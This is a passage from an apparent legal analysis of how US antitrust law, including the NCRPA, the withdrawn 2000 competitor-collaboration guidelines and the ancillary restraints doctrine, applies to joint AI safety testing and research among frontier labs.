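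**A ban on training on outputs** protects the developer against distillation, and a court would probably accept it without difficulty. The ban should still allow classifiers, small models that sort answers into safe and unsafe, because testers may need them to score thousands of conversations. OpenAI's *Business Terms* of November 2023 allowed customers to train classifiers on outputs as long as they did not distribute the classifiers to others. A safety agreement could keep that limit but let testers share a classifier with the developer whose model they are testing.

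Destroying outputs after the study reduces the risk of leaks and later misuse, but destroying them immediately would leave the tester unable to defend its findings if the developer disputed them. The ban on retaining data in the contract proposed in 2026 could have had that effect. A better arrangement would keep the transcripts for a fixed period after publication, perhaps with a neutral custodian. It would also need an exception for evidence, because companies facing a lawsuit have to preserve relevant records. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are defendants in *Buist*.

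The developer should see the findings before publication, early enough to correct errors in them and fix dangerous flaws in its model. Bowman and colleagues describe such an exchange in the 2025 exercise. A fixed period, such as 30 days, with a short extension for a serious unfixed vulnerability, gives the developer enough time. An open-ended delay would let it hold up publication until it had replaced the model and buyers no longer cared about the findings.

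Before the tester publishes its report, the developer may ask it to remove trade secrets, personal data and instructions that would help criminals, but should not be able to remove a low score or an unfavourable comparison. The agreement should state this expressly and override any general ban on using the developer's name. It could also let the developer publish a reply alongside the report, so that the developer can answer unfair criticism without having a veto.

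If the developer can end the contract whenever it likes, testers may soften their criticism to keep their access, even if they have a formal right to publish. A fixed term, with suspension allowed only for specified breaches, would give them more independence.

### One rival admitted, another refused

Suppose Google gave Anthropic this kind of access to Gemini but refused it to a start-up with 40 employees that had never had special access. If Google made the decision alone, the start-up would have no Section 1 claim about the refusal. A Section 2 claim would be weak unless Google had monopoly power. Unlike the plaintiff in *Aspen Skiing*, the start-up would have no history of cooperation with Google, and it could probably still buy access to the public model.

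Google could also have good reasons to give Anthropic access and refuse the start-up. Anthropic can offer tests of Claude in return and has the staff to run a large study. A small company may have weaker security, and every additional tester takes up engineers' time. These reasons would be more convincing if Google wrote them down in advance and applied them to everyone. If Google refused the start-up because it lacked secure storage, then admitted a large lab with the same problem, that would suggest another motive.

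If Anthropic asks Google to keep the start-up out and Google agrees, the two companies have made an agreement about a competitor, which a plaintiff could challenge under Section 1. An exclusive-access clause in their contract would raise the same issue. The exclusion could do real harm if large customers began to demand proof that another frontier lab had tested a model, because the start-up might be unable to get that proof however safe its product was. Google could reduce the problem by offering smaller developers a cheaper form of access, with fewer prompts and no view of the model's private reasoning, on published conditions.

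### A safe harbour for testers

Negotiating a separate agreement for every test is slow, and testers are in a weak position when they need permission from a company they may criticise. In 2024, a group of AI researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that developers make standing promises to independent testers who act in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. A legal safe harbour would protect testers from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect them from account suspension. The group reported that OpenAI, after reading a draft of the proposal, extended its existing safe harbour to cover academic research on model safety.

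The proposal fits universities and independent researchers better than competitors. A university has little to gain commercially from copying a frontier model. A rival lab could profit from it, so a developer cannot infer the rival's good faith from a promise to publish. Labs have mostly given rivals individual permission, such as the relaxed filters in 2025 and Anthropic's statement that OpenAI could still run evaluations.

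A lab could publish a standard access agreement and open it to any developer that met its security conditions. Rivals would know in advance what they could test, and the lab would have less room to favour a friendly competitor or punish a critical one. The antitrust risk would be small if each lab adopted such an agreement on its own, but it would rise if the largest labs decided together which developers could qualify.

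## The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

A written agreement between labs can also reduce what they would owe if a court found that their project broke antitrust law. The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (NCRPA) requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, whether or not the partners told the government about it. If they do notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss instead of three times that amount. A research venture that harms competition on balance is still illegal, and the government can still ask a judge to stop it.

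Congress passed the first version of the Act in October 1984, soon after American computer makers had set up a joint research company called MCC. Felstead, citing a legal history by John Scott, writes that the Act's supporters blamed the threat of lawsuits and automatic condemnation for holding back American technology. The 1984 Act covered only research and development. The *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993* extended it to joint production and gave it its present name, and in 2004 Congress extended it to organizations that develop technical standards. The text is now in sections 4301 to 4306 of Title 15 of the US Code.

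### What counts as a joint venture

Section 4301 defines a joint venture as any "group of activities" by two or more persons for a purpose on the Act's list. This is far broader than the everyday meaning, since the partners don't have to form a company or share a building. The listed purposes include the systematic study of observable facts, the development or testing of basic engineering techniques, the experimental testing of models and prototypes, the collection, exchange and analysis of research information, and joint production. The partners may keep their work confidential, patent the results and license them.

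Congress presumably meant engineering models when it wrote "models" in 1984. A court could read the word to include language models, but labs would rarely need that reading, because testing how a model answers dangerous requests is a systematic study of observable facts, which the Act also covers. Felstead thinks jointly designed red-teaming protocols (plans for attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and shared technical benchmarks would likely qualify.

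| Project | Part of the definition it fits | What would fall outside the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Joint red-teaming | Systematic study of observable facts | Telling testers about prices or launch plans that they don't need to know |
| Shared safety benchmark | Developing and testing engineering techniques | An agreement to sell only models that pass |
| Pooled interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings | Theoretical analysis and experimentation | A promise to give up separate interpretability research |
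| Exchange of incident reports | Collection, exchange and analysis of research or production information | Sales or cost figures that the analysis doesn't require |
| Promise not to train a model | None, if it stands alone | The promise itself |

### What the Act leaves out

Congress listed eight kinds of conduct that do not count as part of a joint venture. Some are excluded only if the project does not reasonably need them. Competitors may exchange information about costs, sales, prices, marketing or production, for instance, if the research requires it. A team studying an incident might need to know how many customers used the faulty model, but it would not need next year's prices.

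The exclusion for marketing is stricter. It covers any agreement "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving the marketing, distribution, or provision" of a member's products. The only exceptions concern what the venture itself produces or invents, so a good safety reason would not bring such an agreement within the Act.

If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built a shared test of whether models help users make biological weapons, the Act would cover designing the test, running it and analysing the results. It would not cover a clause that barred members from selling any model with a score below 80, because that restricts what they may offer customers. The Act would probably also exclude a clause that made every member print its score in its advertisements, since the exclusion applies to requirements as well as restrictions. The rest of the project should keep its protection, because the Act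 removes only the excluded activity from the definition, not the whole venture.

The Act also excludes agreements that restrict or require members' participation in other research, unless the terms are reasonably required to prevent misuse of the venture's results or of confidential information that a member contributed. If Google showed Anthropic's researchers the weights of a Gemini model (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the companies could argue that those researchers should not work on Anthropic's own model training for a time. That argument would not justify closing Anthropic's separate interpretability team. The exclusion also covers agreements about inventions made outside the venture, so a clause that forced each lab to share everything it learned about interpretability would need the same justification.

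A promise not to train a model would almost certainly fall outside the Act. If training counts as research, the promise is excluded because it restricts members' other research and has little to do with protecting secrets. If training counts as production, a separate exclusion covers any restriction on what members produce outside the venture, even one the project needs. Felstead also thinks the Act may not cover development pauses.

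Ordinary antitrust law applies to an agreement that falls outside the NCRPA. Such an agreement is not automatically illegal, but a court may use the per se rule and award treble damages.

### The guaranteed rule of reason

Section 4302 rules out per se condemnation of conduct inside the definition, under both federal antitrust law and similar state laws. The court must consider all relevant effects on competition, including effects on research and development markets. Where appropriate, it must also consider worldwide capacity. This could help a venture among the leading American labs, because their combined position would look less dominant if the court counted foreign developers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes Chinese labs as only months behind.

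Even without the Act, courts would probably apply the rule of reason to most genuine research ventures. The Act's guarantee of that standard mainly gives the partners certainty before they start and avoids an argument over which standard applies if someone sues.

Felstead points out a gap in the guarantee. The Act's definition of a joint venture is broad enough to include cooperation without a contract, but section 4302 protects a person only "in making or performing a contract" to carry out the venture. If an Anthropic researcher phones a counterpart at Google to describe a new jailbreak, and no agreement between the companies covers the call, the call might be part of a joint venture under the Act and still not qualify for the guarantee.

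The section does not require the contract to be in writing, so the companies could argue that they had an oral one. But this defence would help the plaintiff prove an agreement, which a Section 1 claim requires.

### Damages and legal fees

Suppose business customers sue three labs over a joint testing project and convince a court that the project unlawfully restrained competition and cost them $200 million. If the labs had not filed a notification, the customers would recover $600 million.

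If the labs had notified the agencies in time, section 4303 would limit the customers to $200 million plus interest from the date of the injury until judgment. The court can reduce or refuse the interest if awarding it would be unjust. At an assumed simple interest rate of 4% a year, three years of interest would add $24 million, for a total of $224 million. Notification would therefore save the labs $376 million. They would have to pay the customers' legal costs in either case, and the customers could still collect the whole award from any one of them.

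The saving would be smaller if some of the loss came from conduct that the notification did not cover. If $50 million of the loss came from a side agreement on prices, damages for that part would still be tripled to $150 million. The remaining $150 million of the loss would be compensated at its actual value, bringing the award to $300 million before interest.

The limit also applies only to claims filed after the notification takes effect, so a new notification could not reduce the damages claimed in the *Buist* class action. The slowdown alleged there would probably fall outside the Act anyway. The limit does not protect conduct that violates an earlier court order against the same activity.

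The same limit applies to state attorneys general who sue on behalf of residents and to plaintiffs who claim damages under state law. It does not apply to injunctions, so a court could still order the labs to end the project.

Section 4304 changes the rules on legal fees, whether or not the partners have filed a notification. In an ordinary antitrust case, only a winning plaintiff recovers its lawyers' fees. In a case about a joint venture, a defendant that substantially wins can also recover its fees if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. A court can reduce either side's award for bad conduct during the case. These rules may discourage a speculative suit, but a plaintiff with a plausible claim faces little risk from them.

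### How notification works

Under section 4305, any member may notify the Justice Department and the FTC on the venture's behalf within 90 days of the signing of the written agreement that forms it. The member must send the notification to both agencies at the same time, naming the parties and describing the venture's nature and objectives. To keep the damages limit, the venture must also report any change in membership within 90 days of the change.

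One of the agencies then has 30 days to publish a short notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The damages limit takes effect on publication or after the 30 days, whichever comes first. The rest of the filing stays confidential. The partners may withdraw the filing before publication, but they then lose its protection.

Publication doesn't mean the agencies have approved the venture. They don't decide whether it is lawful, and neither side in a later antitrust case can use their handling of the notification to support its arguments on the merits.

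Section 4306 adds conditions for joint production. The main facilities must be in the United States, and any foreign company that controls a member must come from a country whose antitrust law treats American firms equally in such ventures. A safety project that only does research does not have to meet these conditions, even if it includes foreign partners.

### MLCommons

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that builds AI benchmarks, has used the Act since it filed its first notification on 15 September 2020. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2020) lists 46 original members. Some are direct competitors, including the AI developers Google, Microsoft and Facebook, and the chip makers Nvidia, Intel and AMD. The notice describes joint research on "the measurement and validation of machine learning" and a plan to publish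 the results.

The consortium later expanded into safety, and in December 2024 it launched AILuminate, a safety benchmark for language models. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), the working group behind it included academics, civil society representatives and technical experts from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm. The group collects safety tests, combines them into benchmarks for particular uses, and summarises the results so that non-experts can use them. One purpose, according to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*, is to help consumers and businesses decide what to buy.

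A benchmark of this kind fits the NCRPA's definition as long as buyers and developers remain free to decide how to use the scores. It also seems to fit the purpose that MLCommons notified in 2020, since a safety benchmark measures machine learning systems. The 2020 notice also mentions any other activities that the board may approve, but labs should be cautious about relying on that phrase. The damages limit applies only to conduct within the scope of a notification, and a court might doubt that such general wording covers a project nobody had planned at the time. Filing an additional notification, which the Act allows, would be a safer way to cover a new kind of work.

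MLCommons' *Our Members* puts the current membership at more than 125 companies, academics and researchers, and the consortium says it welcomes anyone on a non-discriminatory basis. Its filings show frequent changes in membership. A December 2024 filing included Huawei among the new members (Department of Justice, 2025). In October 2025, MLCommons reported that Amazon.com Services had joined and Alibaba had left (Department of Justice, 2026).

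On 29 January 2026, MLCommons reported more new members but no change in its planned activity, according to a March notice from the Department of Justice (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears in the original list or among the changes in these filings, though either could have joined through another update.

To keep its protection, a venture must report changes in membership within 90 days. MLCommons filed one update on 13 June 2024 and the next on 2 December, 172 days later, so the December filing could be on time only for members that had joined or left since early September. The notices do not give joining dates, so they do not show whether any member was reported late. The Justice Department took 95 days to publish the December filing, but under the Act the protection it gave would have started after 30 days.

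Other technology groups also use the Act. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* records membership changes that the AI Infrastructure Alliance filed in December 2024. The Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language, files similar updates.

### Why the frontier labs seem not to have filed

No published notification appears to come from the Frontier Model Forum or to name OpenAI or Anthropic as a party. This is fairly good evidence that they have not used the Act, because the agencies are supposed to publish every notification that the parties don't withdraw. It is not conclusive, since a filing may be recent or hard to find.

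Much of the Frontier Model Forum's work would probably qualify under the Act. The Forum's *FMF Response AI Action Plan RFI* (2025) describes efforts to use its members' technical expertise to develop best practices for managing national security and public safety risks from frontier AI. In March 2025 the Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members, though Felstead notes that few details are public. If the members formed a new venture by signing that agreement, their 90 days to notify the agencies ended by June 2025. A new agreement for a new venture would give them another 90 days to notify them.

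The labs may have decided that notification was not worth the trouble. A damages suit over an exchange of safety findings is unlikely, and a notice would make public which companies were working together. They may also have held back because they were unsure how to describe fast-changing research.

The Just Security article takes that last explanation much further, arguing that formal contracts will often be unhelpful or inappropriate for AI security work, so that notification "will generally not be available". Its authors are also advocating new legislation. They developed a legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which later gave input on a bill in Congress.

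The argument is convincing for unplanned contact between researchers. Someone who finds an attack that works on several companies' models may need to warn the others within hours, and a start-up that has signed nothing with its competitors has no joint venture to report under the Act. According to the article, in-house lawyers also cannot easily authorise researchers to contact other labs while the law is unclear.

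The objection that the Act requires too much formality is much less convincing for regular cooperation. Labs can start work without approval as soon as they sign an agreement, and they have up to 90 days after signing to notify the agencies. One framework agreement could cover years of incident reports, including urgent ones, if it described that exchange clearly. MLCommons' safety group schedules weekly meetings, and its members don't need a new contract for each one. Frontier labs are also willing to consider contracts with each other, as the 2026 negotiations between OpenAI and Anthropic over model testing showed.

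The Act's limited coverage is a more serious problem than its paperwork. One of Just Security's main examples is the distillation of American models by Chinese developers. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that antitrust concerns had made its members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. An agreement to share evidence of suspicious accounts or prompts could fit the Act's definition. But the article also considers an agreement to limit who gets early access to new models, which would fall under the Act's marketing exclusion.

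### Proposals to amend the Act

Felstead would keep the NCRPA's basic structure but add a narrow exception for development pauses. Labs would have to show that a pause was linked to reducing a risk, such as a newly found vulnerability or unexpected capability, and agree on it through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. He thinks this would let labs coordinate on essential safety work while enforcers could still act against truly anticompetitive agreements. He admits that gridlock in Congress is a serious obstacle and offers the proposal as a starting point.

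His amendment might achieve less than he hopes. To cover a pause fully, Congress would have to change the exclusions for marketing, production and members' other research. A court would then judge the pause under the rule of reason, where *Professional Engineers* would still prevent the labs from arguing that competition itself is unsafe. Just Security similarly notes that public safety justifications "do not fare well" even under the rule of reason. Unless Congress also told courts to count lower risk as a benefit, the labs could still lose the case, though the amendment would spare them automatic condemnation and, if they notified the agencies, treble damages.

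The leading labs could also abuse a pause by calling one when a smaller competitor was about to catch up, or by setting the trigger so that it mainly affected other companies' models. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has voiced a similar suspicion about requests for exemptions. Felstead's conditions are meant to prevent such abuse, but he does not specify who would review a pause or decide to end it. Without an independent reviewer, the companies that benefit from a pause would also judge whether it was necessary.

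A smaller amendment could remove the contract requirement that Felstead identifies in section 4302. Courts would then have to apply the rule of reason to an urgent call between researchers, the situation where Just Security's criticism is strongest. But the requirement is a useful safeguard because a contract records what the partners set out to do. Without one, they could more easily describe a conversation about launch dates as safety research after being sued.

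Felstead also asks whether an independent auditor that tests several labs' models could qualify under the Act as a standards development organization, which gets the rule of reason for its work on voluntary standards. The list of exclusions for this work is shorter than the one for joint ventures and does not mention limits on production. But the organization would need open procedures, a balance of interests, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. More importantly, the Act's definition of such an organization does not include the companies that take part. An auditor might therefore gain protection for writing a standard on when to pause, while the labs that agreed to follow it would still face ordinary antitrust liability.

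Felstead's other main suggestion is a separate exemption based on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which allows companies to exchange information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. He sees considerable merit in a 2025 draft by the Law Reform Institute that would do the same for frontier model risks. Such an exemption would protect labs more than the NCRPA does, because the exchange would no longer be a violation and would not require a contract or a notification.

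On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a bill that takes this approach, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect coordinated delays as well as information sharing, as long as the companies could prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address the risks the bill lists. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before they delayed a model, whereas partners under the NCRPA may notify the agencies after they have begun working together. A court could still stop a delay that seemed likely to make the danger worse.

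## The withdrawn federal guidelines on competitor collaboration

The Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice's *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) explained how the agencies would judge joint projects, including research, production, marketing and purchasing. The agencies wrote the Guidelines partly because they feared that companies were avoiding useful projects because they believed antitrust law was hostile to cooperation. The agencies withdrew the Guidelines in December 2024. As of mid-November 2026, they do not appear to have published a replacement, even in draft.

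### How the agencies analysed a collaboration

The agencies first asked whether an agreement was of a type that almost always raises prices or reduces output. They would challenge such an agreement as per se illegal unless it was reasonably necessary to a genuine integration. An integration required the partners to combine money, technology or other assets to achieve something they could not achieve separately, and merely coordinating their decisions was not enough.

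One of the agencies' hypothetical examples resembles a pause in AI development. Three makers of flashlight batteries can each produce a battery that lasts 100 years, but they expect to earn less in total if all of them sell it. They therefore agree to keep using a component that prevents batteries from lasting that long. The agencies would probably have challenged this as per se illegal, because the companies did no work together and only agreed not to sell a better product. Labs that agreed to withhold a model would have a safety motive that the battery makers lacked, but that motive would not count as integrating their business activities.

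The agencies judged every other agreement under the rule of reason, comparing competition under the agreement with the competition likely without it. If the partners clearly had no market power, the inquiry could end quickly. Otherwise, the agencies usually calculated market shares and examined how far the partners could still compete, for example whether each could run its own projects and who controlled the important assets. They also asked whether new competitors could enter. They weighed the harm against the benefits only if harm still seemed likely, and the partners had to support the benefits with verifiable evidence. The agencies gave less weight to delayed benefits because these are harder to predict, which could have counted against a safety project meant to prevent a rare accident years later.

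The agencies thought most joint research was good for competition. They worried mainly that partners might use a collaboration to slow down their research, especially if the partners already sold a profitable product that the new research could displace.

### The two safety zones

The Guidelines also contained two safety zones, which were sets of conditions under which the agencies would not challenge a project "absent extraordinary circumstances".

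The general zone covered projects whose partners and venture together had no more than 20% of each affected market. Two companies with 6% each and a venture with 3% would qualify with a combined 15%, but a third partner with 6% would raise the total to 21% and take the project outside the zone. Two leading AI labs would probably exceed 20% of any market limited to frontier models. The agencies defined markets by asking what customers would buy instead if prices rose. Customers can't replace a frontier model with a word processor, so the labs probably could not qualify by using their share of all business software, even if it were below 20%.

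The research zone applied when the agencies were concerned about an innovation market, meaning competition to develop new products or processes. A project qualified, regardless of market shares, if at least three other independently controlled research efforts had the specialised assets and the incentive to do research that could closely substitute for the project's own.

Neither safety zone protected agreements that were per se illegal or so plainly harmful that the agencies would challenge them without a detailed market study. The zones would therefore not have protected a coordinated pause. The Department of Justice explained in a paper on safety zones in general that conduct inside a zone could still be challenged.

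### The research zone applied to two, four and six labs

Suppose several frontier labs jointly study how to detect deception by examining a model's internal workings. The research zone requires three capable efforts outside the venture. A two-lab project therefore needs at least five capable efforts in the whole field, a four-lab project seven and a six-lab project nine. The table applies the test to three hypothetical fields.

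| Labs in the project | 6 capable efforts in the field | 8 capable efforts | 12 capable efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4 outside: qualifies | 6 outside: qualifies | 10 outside: qualifies |
| Four | 2 outside: does not qualify | 4 outside: qualifies | 8 outside: qualifies |
| Six | None outside: does not qualify | 2 outside: does not qualify | 6 outside: qualifies |

The number of organizations that could do comparable research depends on what the research requires. If it needs full access to a model as capable as the labs' newest, perhaps only other frontier developers qualify. If researchers can learn the same things from models whose weights anyone may download, well-funded universities and non-profits might count too. If the tests need only an API, still more organizations would count.

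Besides technical ability, the agencies considered an effort's scale, funding, staff and timing, and whether it could bring its results to market, alone or through others. A university team might do excellent work but have too small a budget to replace a joint project by four labs. A non-profit evaluator with no model of its own could argue that developers would use its methods. A Chinese developer might have the necessary engineers and computing power, but the partners would also have to show that it had an incentive to do this kind of safety research.

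Labs that relied on the zone would have had to argue that many others could do the research, which is in tension with the claim that they had to cooperate because no single lab could do the work alone. They would also have gained little when many others could do it. The agencies defined an innovation market only when the ability to do the research depended on specialised assets or characteristics of specific firms, so tests that almost anyone could run would not have raised the concern. The zone mattered most when few organisations could do the work, but the count would also have been most open to dispute in those cases.

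A project inside the research zone could still have faced questions about its effect on the sale of models, because the labs' combined share of sales would probably have been too high for the general zone. But falling outside both zones did not make a project illegal, and the agencies stressed that many such projects were beneficial.

### The withdrawal of December 2024

The Justice Department and the FTC announced the withdrawal on 11 December 2024, a few weeks before a change of administration. The FTC had voted 3–2 for it, with both Republican commissioners dissenting, according to Baker McKenzie's *DOJ and FTC Withdraw Competitor Collaboration Guidance*.

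The agencies gave their reasons in a joint statement, *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors*. They said the Guidelines relied partly on policies the agencies had since abandoned, including old merger guidelines, and did not reflect court decisions since 2000 or address newer technologies such as AI and algorithmic pricing. The Guidelines also risked creating safe harbours with "no basis in federal antitrust statutes". The agencies advised companies to consult the statutes and case law instead.

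The agencies' point about abandoned policies is sound, but their point about court decisions is weaker. Vinson & Elkins' *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Longstanding Competitor Collaborations Guidance* calls it debatable and notes that the agencies did not explain how the cases had changed the law. In *Alston*, one of the cases they cited, the Supreme Court used the same rule of reason that the Guidelines had described. The Guidelines' failure to address AI was a reason to update them, but not obviously a reason to withdraw them without a replacement.

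The dissenters objected mainly to how the majority withdrew the guidelines. Andrew Ferguson, who later became FTC chair, supported revising guidance from time to time but disapproved of the withdrawal so close to the presidential transition, according to Mondaq's *Out with the old in with the statutes and caselaw again*. Melissa Holyoak criticised the majority for offering no replacement and no plan for one.

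### What the withdrawal changed

The withdrawal changed no statute and overruled no precedent. The Guidelines described only how the agencies intended to use their discretion, so they never protected companies from private lawsuits. The NCRPA still guarantees that joint research is judged under the rule of reason. The agencies also expressly kept their 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, in which they said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns.

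The withdrawal left lawyers without numerical thresholds they could cite to clients. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), which collects the views of former enforcers and other antitrust experts, one contributor calls such bright lines very helpful in advising companies. Small developers probably lost more than the frontier labs, because two start-ups could have relied on the 20% safety zone, while two market leaders' combined share would probably have been too large.

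OpenAI and Anthropic still tested each other's models about six months after the withdrawal. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre, argues that the damage appears mostly in projects that companies narrow, delay or never begin. It cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had started sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation, but were unsure how much they could lawfully share.

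That is evidence of real uncertainty, but the old Guidelines would not have removed it. They had no safety zone specifically for exchanging information, only general advice, such as that sharing future business plans is riskier than sharing historical data. The labs would still have needed a lawyer to advise on sharing logs of suspicious accounts.

### The inquiry of 2026

On 23 February 2026, the two agencies asked the public whether they should issue new guidance. The Department of Justice's announcement, *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance* (2026), quotes Ferguson describing the withdrawal as "made entirely out of spite and resentment". The agencies asked which topics needed guidance, which new technologies and business models raised questions, and which legal, economic or technological developments they should consider. Their examples included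 joint licensing, algorithmic pricing, data sharing and labour collaborations, but not AI safety. They set a deadline of 24 April for comments.

Several commenters raised the subject themselves. ICLE asked the agencies to restore the 20% zone and to add one for joint research by companies with up to 25% of a market, as the European Union has done since July 2023. ICLE also proposed a two-year grace period for ventures that outgrow the limit. It argued that companies invest too little in research because rivals benefit from the results without paying, and that joint projects can correct this. The proposal would do little for the largest AI labs if their combined share is well above 25%.

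Abbott (2026), a former FTC general counsel, argues in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* that current market shares are a poor guide in fast-changing industries. Writing for the market-oriented Mercatus Center, he proposes defining protected projects by what the partners do instead. Protected activities would include joint research, red-teaming protocols and common methods for testing safety. Agreements on price or output would not be protected, nor would needless exchanges of sensitive information or rules that exclude rivals without a technical or investment-based reason. This approach would help frontier labs much more than a share limit, but the agencies would have to decide which activities are really about safety.

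*CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, concentrates on AI. It asks for a safe harbour that covers security work as well as problems such as hallucinations, where a model states falsehoods as fact. It also argues that the 2014 cybersecurity statement is too narrow, because it deals with technical data such as IP addresses and does not adequately cover jailbreaks or other weaknesses in a model. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, agreed that new guidelines would fill a gap. All four organisations generally favour lighter regulation or represent industry, so their agreement is weak evidence of how widely others share their view.

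The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, and in November several of the Chamber's experts were still hoping for guidance.

### What enforcers said in autumn 2026

Two current and two former officials commented on the debate over slowing AI development, but their comments did not amount to a position on joint testing. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Ferguson was referring to requests of this kind when he complained about barriers to new competitors, and he said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted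 more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on development limits.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more encouraging. According to a law-firm article on Mondaq, he suggested that existing law could allow coordination on safety and referred to the 2014 cybersecurity statement. He also said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". A meeting may help a lab's lawyers, but it does not commit the department to anything. The department was also reportedly considering guidance on AI safety.

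Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, and Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, both served in the administration that withdrew the Guidelines. Kanter said that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Khan said that existing laws already cover dangerous products and contain no exemption for AI. She was speaking about the law in general, not approving or opposing joint research.

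Woodward and Kanter agree, across party lines, that current law allows some joint safety work. Neither said which projects they had in mind, and a lab's lawyers need to know whether the law allows such work on a rival's unreleased model.

### Should safety zones return?

The best argument for new safety zones is that they would reduce legal uncertainty at little expense, since a full rule-of-reason analysis takes time and money even when a project is harmless. The agencies' 2014 statement on sharing cyber threat data also shows that they can address a technical subject without waiting for Congress. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposed that statement as a model for AI five months before the agencies withdrew the guidelines. Like cyber threat data, most findings about a model's flaws are technical and reveal little about prices or business plans.

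The agencies' main objection in 2024, that safety zones have no basis in the statutes, is not very persuasive. ICLE answers that a zone confers no immunity and that the agencies use it only to tell companies where they do not plan to spend their limited enforcement resources. Enforcers make such choices whether or not they publish them.

A more serious concern is that labs could abuse a zone for "AI safety" by putting that label on agreements about release dates or on tests that only large companies can afford. One expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The 2000 Guidelines would have been a poor model for such a zone, because the agencies expressly left out the effects of standard setting and of shutting out companies that do not take part. Specific examples of permitted work would be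 safer than a general exception for safety, particularly if the agencies stated that each lab must remain free to decide what it releases.

New zones may also be unnecessary. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing procedures already allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests. For instance, a lab can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular proposal. Two of the Chamber's experts suggest such letters, and one asks for prompt replies. Published guidance would still help a small developer that cannot afford to prepare its own request.

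A judge in a private lawsuit might find the agencies' guidance persuasive, but the agencies can withdraw it quickly. In 2024, three FTC commissioners and the Justice Department were enough to end a policy that had lasted 24 years. A multi-year research project could easily outlast the guidance that persuaded the labs to start it.

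## Which contract terms a joint safety project can justify

A contract for joint safety research will usually limit what each lab may do outside the project. One lab may want a promise that the others won't hire away its researchers, while another may want limits on how its partners use its data. Under the ancillary restraints doctrine, a court judges such a limit under the rule of reason if it supports a legitimate joint project, even where the same limit would be illegal per se on its own. Courts call a limit on competition that supports no such project a naked restraint.

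### Where the doctrine comes from

In *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel Co.* (1898), Judge William Howard Taft ruled against pipe makers who had arranged among themselves which company would win each contract. The companies argued that they would otherwise have ruined one another. Taft answered that courts did enforce some promises not to compete, such as a bakery seller's promise not to open a rival bakery, or an employee's promise not to use the employer's secrets in a competing business. Each promise is "merely ancillary to the main purpose of a lawful contract", and a judge can use that purpose to decide how much protection the parties need. The pipe makers had no purpose except to avoid competition, so a judge could only have guessed how much competition the public could do without.

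Courts now treat a restraint as ancillary only if it is subordinate to a separate, legitimate transaction and reasonably necessary to achieve that transaction's benefits. A subordinate restraint can still be very important to the deal. *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (Easterbrook 1985) concerned an appliance chain and a building-supplies chain that had opened stores in a shared building and agreed which products each would sell there. The trial judge thought the agreement too important to be ancillary, because the appliance chain would never have built the stores without it. The appeals court took that fact as a reason to apply the rule of reason. The agreement made the new building possible by keeping the neighbour from undercutting the appliance chain on television sets that the chain's staff had demonstrated.

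A restraint unrelated to the project fails the test. Gregory Werden (2007), in *The Ancillary Restraints Doctrine after Dagher*, repeats an appeals court's example of two soft drink companies that research a new flavour together and also fix the prices of their other drinks. The research may be legitimate, but it does not require the price agreement, even if the extra profit makes the research worth paying for.

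A restraint can also be too broad. *Rothery Storage & Van Co. v. Atlas Van Lines* (1986) concerned a moving company whose local agents used its name, equipment and training to win business for themselves. Atlas required them to do their independent work through separate companies that did not use its facilities or services. Judge Robert Bork upheld the rule because it stopped agents from free-riding on Atlas. He added that any part of a restraint that suppresses competition without making the project more efficient is not ancillary.

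### How strict the necessity test is

Courts and officials disagree about how much defendants must show to justify a restraint. Under *Polk Bros.*, it is enough that the restraint, judged as of the time the parties adopted it, may contribute to the venture's success. Werden, a Justice Department economist, also thought the burden was light. He would ask whether something significantly threatened the venture's ability to work well and whether the restraint was a sensible response. Under the stricter 2000 Guidelines, the agencies checked whether the partners could have used practical, significantly less restrictive means.

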